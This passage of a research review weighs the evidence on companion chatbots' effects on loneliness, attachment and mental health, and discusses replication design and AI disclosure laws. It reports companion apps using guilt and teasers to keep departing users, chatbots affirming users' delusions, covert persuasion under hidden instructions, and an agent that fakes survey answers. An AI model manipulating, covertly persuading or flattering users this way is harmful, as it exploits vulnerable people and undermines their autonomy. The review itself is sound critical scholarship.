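Guingrich and Graziano found no overall effect of Replika, but they also proposed a mechanism. In their account, people who want company see the chatbot as more human, and seeing it that way makes it affect their relationships more. They tested this with a mediation analysis, which splits the link between two things into a part that runs through a third thing and a part that doesn't:

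*total link* = (*a* × *b*) + *c*

Here *a* is the link between wanting company on the first day and anthropomorphising the chatbot, *b* is the link between anthropomorphising it and reporting a social impact, and *c* is the remaining link between wanting company and reporting a social impact. In the Replika group, *a* was 0.54, *b* was 0.30 and *c* was 0.13. The total link was therefore 0.54 × 0.30 + 0.13 = 0.29, and anthropomorphism accounted for 0.16 of it, a little over half.

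The calculations are sound, but they show only correlations. The researchers randomly assigned people to use Replika or play word games, but not to want company or see the chatbot as human, and the analysis compares Replika users only with one another. People who enjoyed the app may have rated it higher on every question, including how humanlike it was and how much it helped their friendships. Participants also judged for themselves the app's "impact" on their relationships, and most of those who anthropomorphised it more thought the effect was good. Anthropomorphism made no significant difference on the separate social health scale.

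Results from the word-game group give this explanation some support. Players who attributed more humanlike qualities to the games also reported a greater social impact (*b* = 0.31, almost identical to the value for Replika). Seeing a word game as humanlike is unlikely to change how people get on with their families, so at least part of the link probably reflects how people answer questionnaires.

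The trial also tested the three-factor theory's prediction about loneliness on people who were using a chatbot, unlike the earlier replications, which used gadgets. Lonelier participants did not anthropomorphise Replika more (a correlation of 0.03), though those who wanted company more did (0.40). With only 78 people, a modest link with loneliness remains possible.

Randomising the chatbot version doesn't fully solve the problem with mediation. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned people to sycophantic or neutral AI and attributed 41% of the drop in social satisfaction to a narrower gap between how well people felt understood by humans and by the AI. But they only measured that gap and did not manipulate it. A quarrel with a friend could make someone feel less understood by people and less satisfied with their social life in the same week, whatever the chatbot had said. The same objection applies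 to the claim in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* that chatbots work by making people feel heard.

A better test is to change how human the AI seems and see whether people's social lives change too. Kirk and colleagues came closest to doing this, though their warm and cold models also differed in other ways. The warm models made AI seem considerably more conscious and more like a friend, but after a month their users were about as lonely and socially connected as users of the cold models. This counts against a sizeable effect on the average adult, although an effect might take longer than a month or occur only in vulnerable people. The claim that anthropomorphising a chatbot changes people's relationships with other humans is unconfirmed.

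## Surveys, usage records and case reports on attachment

A month-long trial with a thousand participants can miss harms that take a year to develop or that affect one user in ten thousand. Researchers have looked for these harms in company records, surveys and individual cases. Because this evidence lacks random assignment, it can show how many people do something, or that something happened to someone, but it rarely shows what the chatbot caused. The four grades apply to claims about effects. The quality of a simple count, such as the share of teenagers who have tried a companion chatbot, depends on whom the researchers counted and how.

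### Usage records

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations. To protect privacy, a language model labelled the conversations and no person read them. The labels recorded, for example, whether the chatbot had called the user "honey" and whether the user seemed to depend on it for emotional support. The researchers, from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, focused on people who spoke to ChatGPT aloud, comparing a random sample of them with "power users", who had ranked among the 1,000 heaviest users of the voice feature on at least one day.

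A few people accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. The most detailed analysis covered about 6,000 power users who mostly spoke English. Most of them triggered a typical label in less than 1% of their conversations or never. The labels appeared regularly in the top tenth of users, and in more than half of the conversations of a handful of people. Even among power users, only a minority said in a survey that they considered ChatGPT a friend.

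Usage records are more reliable than people's memories of what they said, but they contain little about the rest of users' lives. For example, Phang and colleagues found that some power users' conversations became more emotional over the study, but could not tell whether the cause was the chatbot or something else, such as a bereavement.

OpenAI published a figure for all its users in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It estimated that about 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025) put the number of weekly users at more than 800 million, which gives:

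*800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people a week*

The company can truthfully call the problem rare, even though it affects over a million people. The yearly total could be higher, because different people may show these signs in different weeks.

The estimate is also uncertain, because even a small error rate can produce many false flags when a condition is rare. Suppose 1,000 in every million users are unhealthily attached, and a detection system catches 900 of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. It would flag 999 people by mistake, more than it flagged correctly. OpenAI gives a similar warning in a footnote. It also estimates that an update cut undesirable replies in conversations about emotional reliance by about 80%, but that figure measures the model's replies, not whether users became less attached.

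The claim that using ChatGPT causes emotional dependence is unconfirmed. But the usage records suggest that we will learn little about the people most at risk by studying average users.

### Following the same people for a year

Panel studies survey the same people repeatedly. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times over 12 months. People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. People whose social use had increased tended to feel more isolated in the next survey.

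A single survey may find that heavy chatbot users are lonely, but it can't show whether the loneliness or the heavy use came first. A panel study can, because it surveys the same people repeatedly. If it tracks changes within each person, it can also rule out explanations based on fixed traits. Lifelong shyness, for example, might make someone both lonely and fond of chatbots, but it wouldn't explain why her loneliness rose after her chatbot use did.

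Other changes during the year could still explain the result. Suppose a woman's closest friends drift away. She might start talking to a chatbot in May and feel badly isolated by September, but she might have felt just as isolated without it. Folk and Dunn asked about major life events, and Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that these did not predict increased chatbot use. That makes a break-up or a house move a less likely explanation, but a fading friendship or worsening depression might not count as a major event.

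The result also depended on the measure. Folk and Dunn measured isolation with a single question. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict lower connection. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests that feelings of isolation change more easily than a person's stable self-image. That explanation is reasonable, but a chance finding on one of the two outcomes would produce the same pattern, and Folk and Dunn call the analysis exploratory. A newspaper article, The Star's *Lonely?*, nevertheless reported that chatbot users came to feel "less socially connected", which the study did not find.

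Another panel study provides weaker evidence than its design suggests. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy use at the start had no significant direct link to later wellbeing. People who used the app heavily at the follow-up had lower wellbeing and spent less time with others in person, and the researchers concluded that chatbots may be displacing human company.

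But the follow-up survey measured chatbot use, time with other people and later wellbeing at the same time, so it can't show which changed first. Someone who lost touch with friends during the year may have turned to the app as a result. The estimated link from early use, through later use, to wellbeing was tiny, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations. 63% of participants did not return, and those who began with heavy use or high wellbeing were especially likely to drop out. The researchers adjusted for this, but adjustment can't fully replace the missing answers.

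The claims that loneliness leads people to chatbots and that social chatbot use makes people lonelier are both unconfirmed. The first claim has better support because it held for both of Folk and Dunn's measures.

### One-off surveys

A one-off survey is well suited to measuring how common something is, provided that the sample resembles the population. De Freitas summarises a 2025 survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 by Common Sense Media, a group that studies children's use of media. In this nationally representative sample, 72% had used an AI companion at least once, 52% used one at least a few times a month and 13% used one daily. The 72% figure gets the most attention, but trying a chatbot once is no sign of attachment. A more relevant finding is that a third had chosen an AI over a person for an important or serious conversation.

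Surveys of attachment often recruit people who are already devoted to their chatbots. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) asked 101 members of Replika forums on Reddit to rate their relationships. The members felt closer to their AI companion than to a close human friend. The researchers don't claim that the sample represents the general population. In a similar survey that De Freitas describes, ChatGPT users ranked the chatbot below all their human relationships.

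Surveys also disagree about whether companion users are lonelier. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* reports that older adults in Guangzhou, China, who used AI for company were less lonely than those who didn't, but that more dependent users were lonelier. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large Japanese study in which AI companion use was associated with higher wellbeing, especially among lonely people. Each pattern could reflect who chooses to use a chatbot. For example, a 75-year-old who is comfortable with new apps may be more likely to try a chatbot and may also find it easier to keep in touch with her family.

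*Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) reanalysed a survey of 467 people who used chatbots socially. Those who felt closest to their chatbot also felt much more cared for and connected in that relationship, but closeness was only weakly linked to general loneliness. Some reported deep companionship without believing that the AI had a mind. If that finding holds up, reminding users that a chatbot has no feelings may do little to prevent attachment, but this is unconfirmed and the evidence is correlational.

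### The students who said Replika stopped a suicide attempt

Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024), in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, report the most striking benefit in this literature. In late 2021 they emailed randomly selected Replika users, and 1,006 students who had used the app for more than a month completed the survey. Thirty of them (3%) volunteered that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide, including one who called it "solely responsible for me not taking my own life".

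These accounts are worth taking seriously, but they can't show how often Replika prevents suicide. The survey left out students who stopped using the app within a month, those who ignored the email and any who had died. It had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many of the thirty would have survived their crisis anyway. The researchers didn't ask directly about suicide prevention, so other students may have had the same experience without mentioning it. The 3% could be too low or too high.

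Replika has also changed since 2021, when it included scripts by clinical psychologists and referred users who mentioned suicide to crisis lines. Papers that cite the study tend to leave out such details. For example, the review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* attributes the 3% to "Replika users" without mentioning that they were all students who had kept using the app. It also cites a test in which none of 29 chatbots responded adequately to a crisis. The claim that companion chatbots prevent suicide is unconfirmed.

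### When users say goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) combined an audit of companion apps with experiments on people. The audit tested how six popular apps responded when a user tried to leave. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye. Across 1,200 farewells, 37% of the replies used emotional pressure. Some appealed to guilt ("You're leaving already?"), while others hinted at something the user would miss, such as a selfie. Five of the six apps used emotional pressure, and the exception was Flourish, a wellness app run as a public benefit corporation.

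The audit is good evidence that these apps produced such messages in 2025. It can't establish that the companies intended them, because a model trained on romantic stories might beg a user to stay without being told to. It also doesn't show how often real users see these messages. The researchers separately checked people's conversations with three chatbots, of which only Flourish was in the audit, and found that 12% to 23% of the conversations included a goodbye. If 37% of those goodbyes drew a manipulative reply, the tactics would appear in about 4% to 9% of conversations. Heavy users would probably see them more often, since more than half of the longest conversations included a goodbye.

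The audit involved no human users, so the researchers ran four preregistered experiments with 3,300 American adults to measure the effects. Manipulative farewells increased people's activity after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. That is the largest increase, not the average, and it may amount to only a few extra messages because people usually do little after saying goodbye. People stayed mainly out of curiosity and anger, not enjoyment. The tactics also made people feel manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app.

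Provisional evidence suggests that manipulative farewells keep people in a conversation longer. The claim that they make people attached is unconfirmed, and anger is a poor sign of attachment.

### Grief after an app changes

In February 2023, after Italian regulators raised concerns about minors, Replika removed a feature for sexual conversations with its AI companions. Companions that had behaved as lovers began replying "let's change the subject". The change works as a natural experiment because users did not choose it. De Freitas and colleagues compared Reddit posts from before and after the change and found more signs of mourning and poor mental health afterward. Because the change was so sudden, it is a more convincing cause of the distress than patterns of use are in an ordinary survey.

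People grieved for other chatbots too. Scientific American describes a man who hoped his companion, Anne, could "come back" after the Soulmate app closed in 2023. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, thousands of users protested. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* reports on an analysis of 1,482 of their posts, which described the loss much as people describe a friend's death.

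Forum posts come mostly from people with something to say, so they can't show how common such grief is. Users also had a reason to write forcefully, because they wanted the old version back, and both companies partly gave in. But the reaction seems to be more than annoyance at a worse product. In another survey De Freitas describes, Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they were asked about, though less than a pet. They did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed. Some users almost certainly grieve, but the claim that app changes commonly damage users' mental health is unconfirmed.

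### Delusions, suicides and lawsuits

The most serious reports concern users who became delusional or died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* covers some of those who became delusional. In *Update on mental health-related work*, OpenAI reports that a court has combined a number of mental health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California.

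A case report can establish that a harm is possible and suggest how it happens. A chat log in which a chatbot agrees that a user is being followed by aircraft is enough evidence, without a trial, that chatbots sometimes reinforce delusions. Company admissions can also help. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI acknowledged that its systems had sometimes not behaved as intended in sensitive situations, and said that safeguards in long conversations were among the things it needed to strengthen. That points to a specific danger for people who talk to a chatbot for hours, which a ten-minute experiment would miss.

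Lawsuits can make such logs public, but a complaint is one side's account, and lawyers choose the cases that best support their argument. Even a verdict against a company would concern only the people in that case and wouldn't show how often the same thing happens to others.

A case report also can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users, again more than a million people, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. In a group that large, some people will die by suicide even if the chatbot has no effect on any of them, and some would die even if it saved many others. The deaths alone therefore can't show whether chatbots raise or lower the suicide rate, and the thirty students' accounts can't either. The claims that chatbots increase the rates of suicide and psychosis are unconfirmed.

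### Why rare harms may still justify precaution

Reassuring averages also can't rule out rare harms. Suppose a month-long trial follows 2,000 people and none of them has a psychotic episode. By a common rule of thumb, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 divided by the number of participants, or 0.15%. At that rate, 1.2 million out of 800 million users would have an episode in a month.

Severe harm to a few people also barely changes an average. If a chatbot lowered the wellbeing of one person in 1,000 by two standard deviations and affected no one else, average wellbeing would fall by 0.002 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues' large trial of warm and cold models could not have detected this, because its margin of error for emotional health was about 0.05.

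This doesn't show that the harm exists, and a trial could miss a rare benefit in the same way. But death is irreversible, and reliable crisis referrals, honest goodbyes and advance notice of major changes would burden users little, even if chatbots played only a small role in these cases. Shutting down companion chatbots that people already rely on needs stronger evidence, because it could cause the grief that Replika's users described and might remove help from someone who is suicidal.

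Researchers could start gathering that evidence by comparing the earlier chatbot use of two groups: patients in hospital with a first psychotic episode, and similar patients in hospital for other reasons. Epidemiologists often study rare diseases this way. The researchers would need chat records from well before the episode, because early psychosis may itself cause someone to stay up all night talking to a chatbot.

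## Designing replications when the AI model keeps changing

Researchers can repeat the elderly-walking experiment with its original word list, but to repeat a chatbot experiment they need the original chatbot, which its owner may have altered or switched off. If the repeat fails, the original finding may have been wrong, the newer model may behave differently, or people may have become used to AI.

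### Models that change or disappear

OpenAI labels its models active, deprecated or shut down. A deprecated model still works, but the company has announced its retirement. OpenAI's first removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT upset many users. The company removed it again in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI then set a July shutdown date for several specialised versions of the model, listed in *Deprecation notice*.

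The Center for Global Development, a research institute, found that planned trials of AI last 11.3 months on average, long enough for more than three generations of models (CGD's *AI RCTs Are Booming* (2026)). *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of the fifteen models it names disappeared even faster, between measurements that ended in June 2026 and a check in mid-August.

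A model can also change while keeping its name. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) call this the versioning problem in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), researchers gave AI shopping agents the same tasks in early August and late September 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 chose in much the same way both times, but Gemini 2.5 Flash favored top-row products more strongly in September. Nobody knows whether changes of this size would alter a chatbot's effect on people.

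An update in the middle of a trial does less damage if all participants get it at once. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run trials of AI. They conclude that the groups remain comparable after a simultaneous update, although the trial then measures the effect of a changing product. If some participants get the new version before others, the comparison between groups may be unfair.

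Replications can be hard to interpret even when the materials stay the same. *Data Replicada #5* (Joe and Leif, 2020) repeated an experiment in which people chose between two laptops, some after instructions to treat each laptop as a person introducing itself. In the original study of 101 people, those instructions made people more likely to choose the laptop with the higher total score, with an effect of 0.45 standard deviations. Two preregistered replications used the same survey with more than 500 people each and found effects of 0.09 and 0.10, neither statistically significant. The original researchers replied that online participants had become less careful and that people may now judge laptops differently. Carelessness is not a convincing explanation, because two recruitment sites gave nearly identical results and the instructions did make the laptops seem more human. But nobody can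 rule out that shoppers had changed in five years, and in a chatbot study the product would probably have changed too.

### Separating the model from the public

The best remedy is to test the original model and a current one in the same month, randomly assigning people to one of the two or to a neutral conversation. If only the original model still had its effect, the difference between the models would explain the failure to replicate. If neither had an effect, the explanation would be either a change in the public or an error in the original study. Looking separately at people who rarely use AI could help distinguish these two explanations, though such people differ from everyone else in other ways.

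Repeating a study with the same model only works if that model still exists. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run the same version years later. Kirk and colleagues used one, Llama-3.1-70B, in their trial of relationship-seeking AI. Velez and colleagues used another open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.2, as the default in their stealth persuasion trial. Only 28% of participants ever switched to the alternative, Claude Sonnet 5, so another team could recreate most of the trial.

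Even an open-weight model can behave differently on different hardware or software, so Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to report both and keep a copy of the model. Even then, the model will answer the same question differently each time. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, recommend comparing the spread of results over many runs instead of expecting identical output. Results from an open-weight model also may not apply to the commercial products most people use, which add undisclosed instructions and filters to the model.

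For commercial models, researchers should at least save the instructions, settings, dates and conversations. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) describes an attempt to repeat a software study. The replication team could not rerun the parts that used a withdrawn model. They also failed to reproduce the results with models that were still available, partly because the original team had left out instructions and software versions.

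*Talk2AI* (2026) records people talking with persuasive AI over time. Before recruiting anyone, a team can also send the saved user messages from collections like this to a new model and compare its replies with the old ones. Velez and colleagues did something similar with 437 opening messages to compare hidden and open persuasion. But transcripts can't replace the chatbot in an experiment, because a reply written for one person's objections won't answer another's.

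Testing several models makes a finding less dependent on any one of them. If chatbots' true effects vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, a trial of one model can estimate the average effect across chatbots only to within about ±0.2, however many people take part. With five models, the margin would be about ±0.09.

Ranking the models is much harder than averaging their results. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) compared five models, but each comparison had a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the study could reliably detect only differences of about 23 points or more.

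It also helps to test a feature that will outlast the model. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) points out that tutoring software changes faster than its functions, such as giving feedback. Similarly, researchers can retest every year whether warm chatbots make people sadder at parting, but a finding about Llama-3.1-70B alone will soon be of little interest.

### How many people a replication needs

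For a comparison of two equal groups, with 90% power and the usual 5% significance threshold, the number of people per group is:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / *d*² ≈ 21 / *d*²

Here *d* is the true effect in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the significance threshold, and 1.28 comes from the power. Detecting an effect of 0.1 takes 21 / 0.01, or about 2,100 people per group. Detecting the stealth trial's estimated effect of 0.034 takes about 18,000 per group, because an effect a third as large needs about nine times as many people.

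Researchers can reduce these numbers by measuring attitudes beforehand. People disagree about basic income long before any chatbot mentions it, and those disagreements make a small effect hard to see. If the earlier answers predict the later ones, the analysis can remove most of that variation. With a correlation of *r* between the two, the required sample shrinks to:

*n* × (1 − *r*²)

In the stealth trial, 1,154 people in the stealth group and 1,412 in the comparison groups answered the final survey. Without adjustment, the standard error would have been about √(1/1,154 + 1/1,412), or 0.04. Velez and colleagues adjusted for six earlier measures of each person's views on basic income, trust in the chatbot, and chatbot use, and got a standard error of 0.018. Precision improves with the square root of the sample size, so the adjustment was equivalent to having about five times as many participants.

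| True effect (standard deviations) | People per group with no earlier measure | With a correlation of 0.7 | With adjustment as effective as in the stealth trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 530 | 270 | 110 |
| 0.1 | 2,100 | 1,100 | 430 |
| 0.034 | 18,000 | 9,300 | 3,700 |

Most studies won't do as well as the stealth trial, because a single question asked once predicts less than six measures do. Asking beforehand can also reveal what the study is about, so it is better to ask some weeks ahead and include questions on other topics.

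If the true effect is 0.034, repeating the stealth trial at its original size would have only about a 60% chance of producing a significant result, even with the same one-sided test.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims about AI, which would raise the 2,100 to about 3,300. It allows a looser threshold for direct replications, which seems right because a replication tests one prediction already on record.

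### When a null result counts as evidence

A non-significant result, like that of the politeness replication, may not rule out an effect big enough to matter. To learn more from a null result, researchers have to decide in advance how small an effect would still be worth acting on.

An equivalence test then checks whether the data rule out effects that large in either direction. The whole 90% confidence interval has to fall between the two limits, with 90% used because the method runs two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. For the stealth trial, that interval runs from about 0.004 to 0.064. If the smallest effect worth acting on is 0.1, the trial is good evidence that hidden persuasion had too little effect to matter. If it is 0.05, the trial doesn't settle the question. Ruling out effects of 0.1 takes about 2,200 people per group if the true effect is zero and there is no baseline measure,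 almost the same number as detecting an effect of 0.1.

Researchers can't determine the right limit statistically, because it depends on what the effect would do in practice. Judging by the stealth trial's figures for its imaginary ballot, an effect as small as 0.1 could mean 3 to 6 percentage points of support, enough to decide many referendums. A much larger effect on how humanlike a chatbot seems might harm nobody. Researchers should therefore agree on the limit with the people who will use the result, and preregister it.

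### Threats to online samples

Participants often guess what a study is about. In the stealth trial, people rated the openly persuasive chat 1.55 standard deviations higher than a neutral chat for "trying to persuade" them. For the chat with hidden arguments, the difference was only 0.13. People who guess the aim don't necessarily adjust their answers, but a replication should measure how much they might have. One way is to add a group that learns what result the researchers hope for without hearing any arguments, as the antisemitism trial did. Another is to measure the outcome days later, in a survey that doesn't mention the chatbot.

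Unequal dropout can create an effect where none exists. Suppose that 5% of people assigned to a persuasive chatbot quit in annoyance, that nobody leaves the other group, and that those who quit would have scored one standard deviation below the rest. The average of those who remain in the chatbot group is then 0.05 standard deviations higher, which is more than the stealth effect. The trial that measured the stealth effect avoided this problem, since 81% of each group finished and those who stayed were similar on 20 characteristics. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with expert persuaders, they found equal return rates in the AI and human groups in three of their studies. AI's lead also remained when they recalculated it under unfavourable assumptions about the people who didn't return.

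The newest threat is survey answers written by AI. Westwood (2025), in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, built an AI agent that passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. It could also work out a study's hypothesis and give answers that supported it. Agents like this could produce the same false positive in many laboratories that recruit from the same website. Agents that ignore the experiment would instead make real effects harder to detect. If they made up 10% of each group, a true effect of 0.1 would shrink to about 0.09, and the study would need about 2,600 people per group instead of 2,100.

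Even before this, there was only weak evidence that attention checks helped, as a reviewer noted in the comments published with Chambers. It is safer to recruit people whose existence someone else has verified. Velez and colleagues emailed registered voters, giving each a single-use code. A real voter could still have a chatbot answer the survey, so researchers should also interview a random sample of participants by phone or in person and check whether their responses match their survey answers.

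### Does loneliness make people humanise chatbots?

The 2008 correlation between loneliness and anthropomorphism came from a study of 20 people, and later experiments that changed people's sense of connection gave conflicting results. None of these studies used a chatbot. A better test would randomly assign people to write about a time they felt excluded, a time they felt close to others, or an ordinary shopping trip. Everyone would then talk to the same open-weight chatbot for ten minutes and rate whether it has feelings and is aware of the conversation. A pilot study should first confirm that answers don't cluster at the bottom of the scale, as they did when people rated alarm clocks.

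If views about chatbots measured a week earlier correlate at 0.7 with these ratings, detecting an effect of 0.1 takes about 1,100 people per group. Recruiting 3,600 people in total would allow for some dropout. The experiment tests the effect of loneliness only if the exclusion group reports feeling lonelier than the shopping group.

If exclusion raised the ratings by 0.1 or more, lawmakers would have a reason to give lonely users extra protection from humanlike design, but they would need a different reason if the experiment ruled out an effect that large. However, the effect of recalling an unhappy memory lasts minutes, and some people are lonely for years. A follow-up could ask the same questions in a trial that relieves loneliness for weeks, such as the one that paired first-year students to text each other.

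### Does hidden persuasion work on another issue?

The second issue should come up often, or the trial will have little to measure. On Velez's platform, everyday money and work made up 4.5% of conversations, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion. A four-day working week would be suitable, because few people have firm views on it and many ask chatbots about their jobs.

One group would use a chatbot with the published hidden instruction, changed only to name the new issue, and the other would use the same chatbot without the instruction. The outcome would be opinion after eight weeks and again a month later, which the original trial never measured. Detecting an effect of 0.034 would take about 3,700 people per group at the end, or 9,200 recruits in total if dropout matched the original trial's. The original team sent nearly five million invitations to get 3,160 participants,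 so at the same response rate this would take more than 14 million. Realistically, only a collaboration of several teams or a company with its own users could do it.

If the true effect is again about 0.034, a trial with 1,000 recruits per group would have a 90% chance of showing that the effect is below 0.1. An effect clearly above 0.1 would mean that the first trial had understated the danger, and would strengthen the case for outside audits of companies' hidden instructions. Another tiny effect, especially if a separate team found it, would justify giving this kind of hidden instruction a lower priority than open persuasion.

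### Does relationship-seeking design cause attachment outside Britain?

Kirk's trial is the easiest of the three to repeat closely, because its model is open-weight. In the replication, American adults would talk to a slightly cold, neutral or moderately warm version every weekday for four weeks. Half of each group would use the original Llama model and half a newer one. Before the trial, volunteers should rate the warmth of every version, as 297 people did for the original, because the same setting may not produce the same warmth in a different model.

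The main outcome would be sadness when conversations end. Researchers should also leave the chatbot available for two weeks after payments stop and count who comes back. If sadness ratings have a standard deviation of about 30 points, half the original effect would be 3 points, or 0.1 standard deviations. Detecting a difference that small would take 2,100 people in each of three groups, or about 7,100 recruits if 89% finish, as they did in Britain.

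The comparison between the warm and neutral versions matters most for policy. If the warm version made people at least 3 points sadder than the neutral one and more of them came back to it, a rule limiting warm design would have a sound basis. If the warm version differed only from the cold one, requiring companies to make their chatbots neutral would probably achieve little.

Lawmakers worry most about teenagers, and the adult results may not apply to them. But assigning a 14-year-old to a chatbot that researchers suspect of causing attachment is hard to defend, even with a parent's permission. It would be better to randomise when teenagers receive a protective change. If a company plans to make its chatbot less relationship-seeking for teenagers, it could introduce the change in random order over several months, and researchers could compare those who have it with those still waiting. Nobody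 would get a riskier product than the one they already use. One practitioner in Paskov and colleagues similarly recommended using phased launches as experiments. The company would still have to warn users and make the change gradually, given how Replika's users reacted to a sudden one.

Teenagers and their parents should both have to consent, and an independent board should be able to stop the trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* adds that researchers should list possible harms in advance, check for them the same way in every group, and treat unequal dropout as a possible sign of harm. Researchers also shouldn't publish teenagers' conversations, even though sharing transcripts helps other teams. Adults in Kirk's trial were quite comfortable telling the chatbot personal things, averaging 68 out of 100.

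The hardest decision is whether to include teenagers who are depressed or have considered suicide. Leaving them out makes the trial safer but provides no evidence about the people most at risk. A reasonable compromise is to start with 16- and 17-year-olds who are well, and to include more vulnerable teenagers only if no serious harm appears and clinicians are available to help. Waiting for perfect safety also has risks, because many teenagers already use AI companions regularly and no trial has tested how the design affects them.

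## What laws and safety policies assume about users

The European Union, California and China all require some chatbots to tell users that they are AI. Lawmakers justify such rules partly with the psychological claim that they protect people from manipulation or dependence. Researchers have directly tested several such claims, and a notice that only identifies the AI did badly.

### The ban on subliminal techniques

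Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques (artificialintelligenceact.eu). According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the ban applies only if the technique aims to distort people's behaviour or has that effect. The technique must also appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, leading them to make a decision they otherwise wouldn't have, and must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Companies that break the rule risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

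The Act doesn't define "subliminal". The law firm Wiggin lists the Commission's examples, which include sounds and pictures that the conscious mind can't register, and hidden images that "may still be processed by the brain and influence behaviour".

This part of the ban matters in practice only if cues that people don't perceive can strongly influence them. The failure of social priming in independent replications gives little reason to think they can, especially since most priming studies used cues that people could see. The priming effects that do replicate involve quick tasks such as identifying an object, not decisions about votes or savings. The claim that AI can change important decisions through unperceived cues is unconfirmed.

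The ban would do little damage if the claim proved false. If a company hid images in its chatbot's replies and they had no effect, they would cause no significant harm, so the ban wouldn't apply. Weak evidence does make the ban harder to enforce, because regulators need a plausible causal link between the technique, the changed behaviour and the harm.

Deceptive techniques are a more realistic concern. Velez and colleagues found only a tiny effect in the stealth trial and conclude that an AI company would have to persuade people openly to achieve much, which would be easier to regulate. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one trial. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, a chatbot steered shoppers toward sponsored products, and only 22.3% of participants in one version and 14.6% in another reported noticing any bias. Regulators therefore can't count on users' complaints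 to reveal this kind of steering.

### Telling people that they are talking to AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required companies to design chatbots to inform people that they are interacting with AI, unless this is already obvious. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) gives the purpose as "reducing the risk of deception and manipulation". The Commission approved the content of its guidance in July. According to the cover note to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the guidance becomes applicable only after formal adoption in all EU languages, but the duty applies regardless.

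California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, has been in force since January 2026. It requires a notice when a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot is human, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

The best test of such notices took place in the week before Article 50 began to apply. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy like those in Hackenburg's earlier British experiments. One group saw no notice. Another saw a card with an "AI-generated" label before the conversation and a banner during it. A third saw the same label and read the chatbot's actual instructions, including those to take a particular side and hide its aim.

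Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a notice and by 13.1 points with the AI label. After adjustment for participants' earlier views, the 90% confidence interval for the label's effect ran from about −2 to 2 points. The label also made no meaningful difference to how warmly people felt towards the chatbot or how manipulative they found it.

Of the participants who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it, but they learned little from it. Even without a label, 98% to 99% of participants said afterwards that they had talked to an AI.

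This experiment therefore can't show what a notice does for someone who believes a chatbot is a person. But in the earlier debunking experiment, participants who thought they were talking to a human expert changed their beliefs about as much as the others did. Research on single messages has found a similar result. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), policy messages shifted opinion by 9.74 points on average. Nearly everyone believed the labels, but the labels made no significant difference to attitudes, judgements of accuracy or willingness to share the message.

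Some older studies seem to conflict with the newer ones. The review *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they had an AI label. But people can judge an argument unpersuasive and still be influenced by it, and the newer studies measured how much people's views changed.

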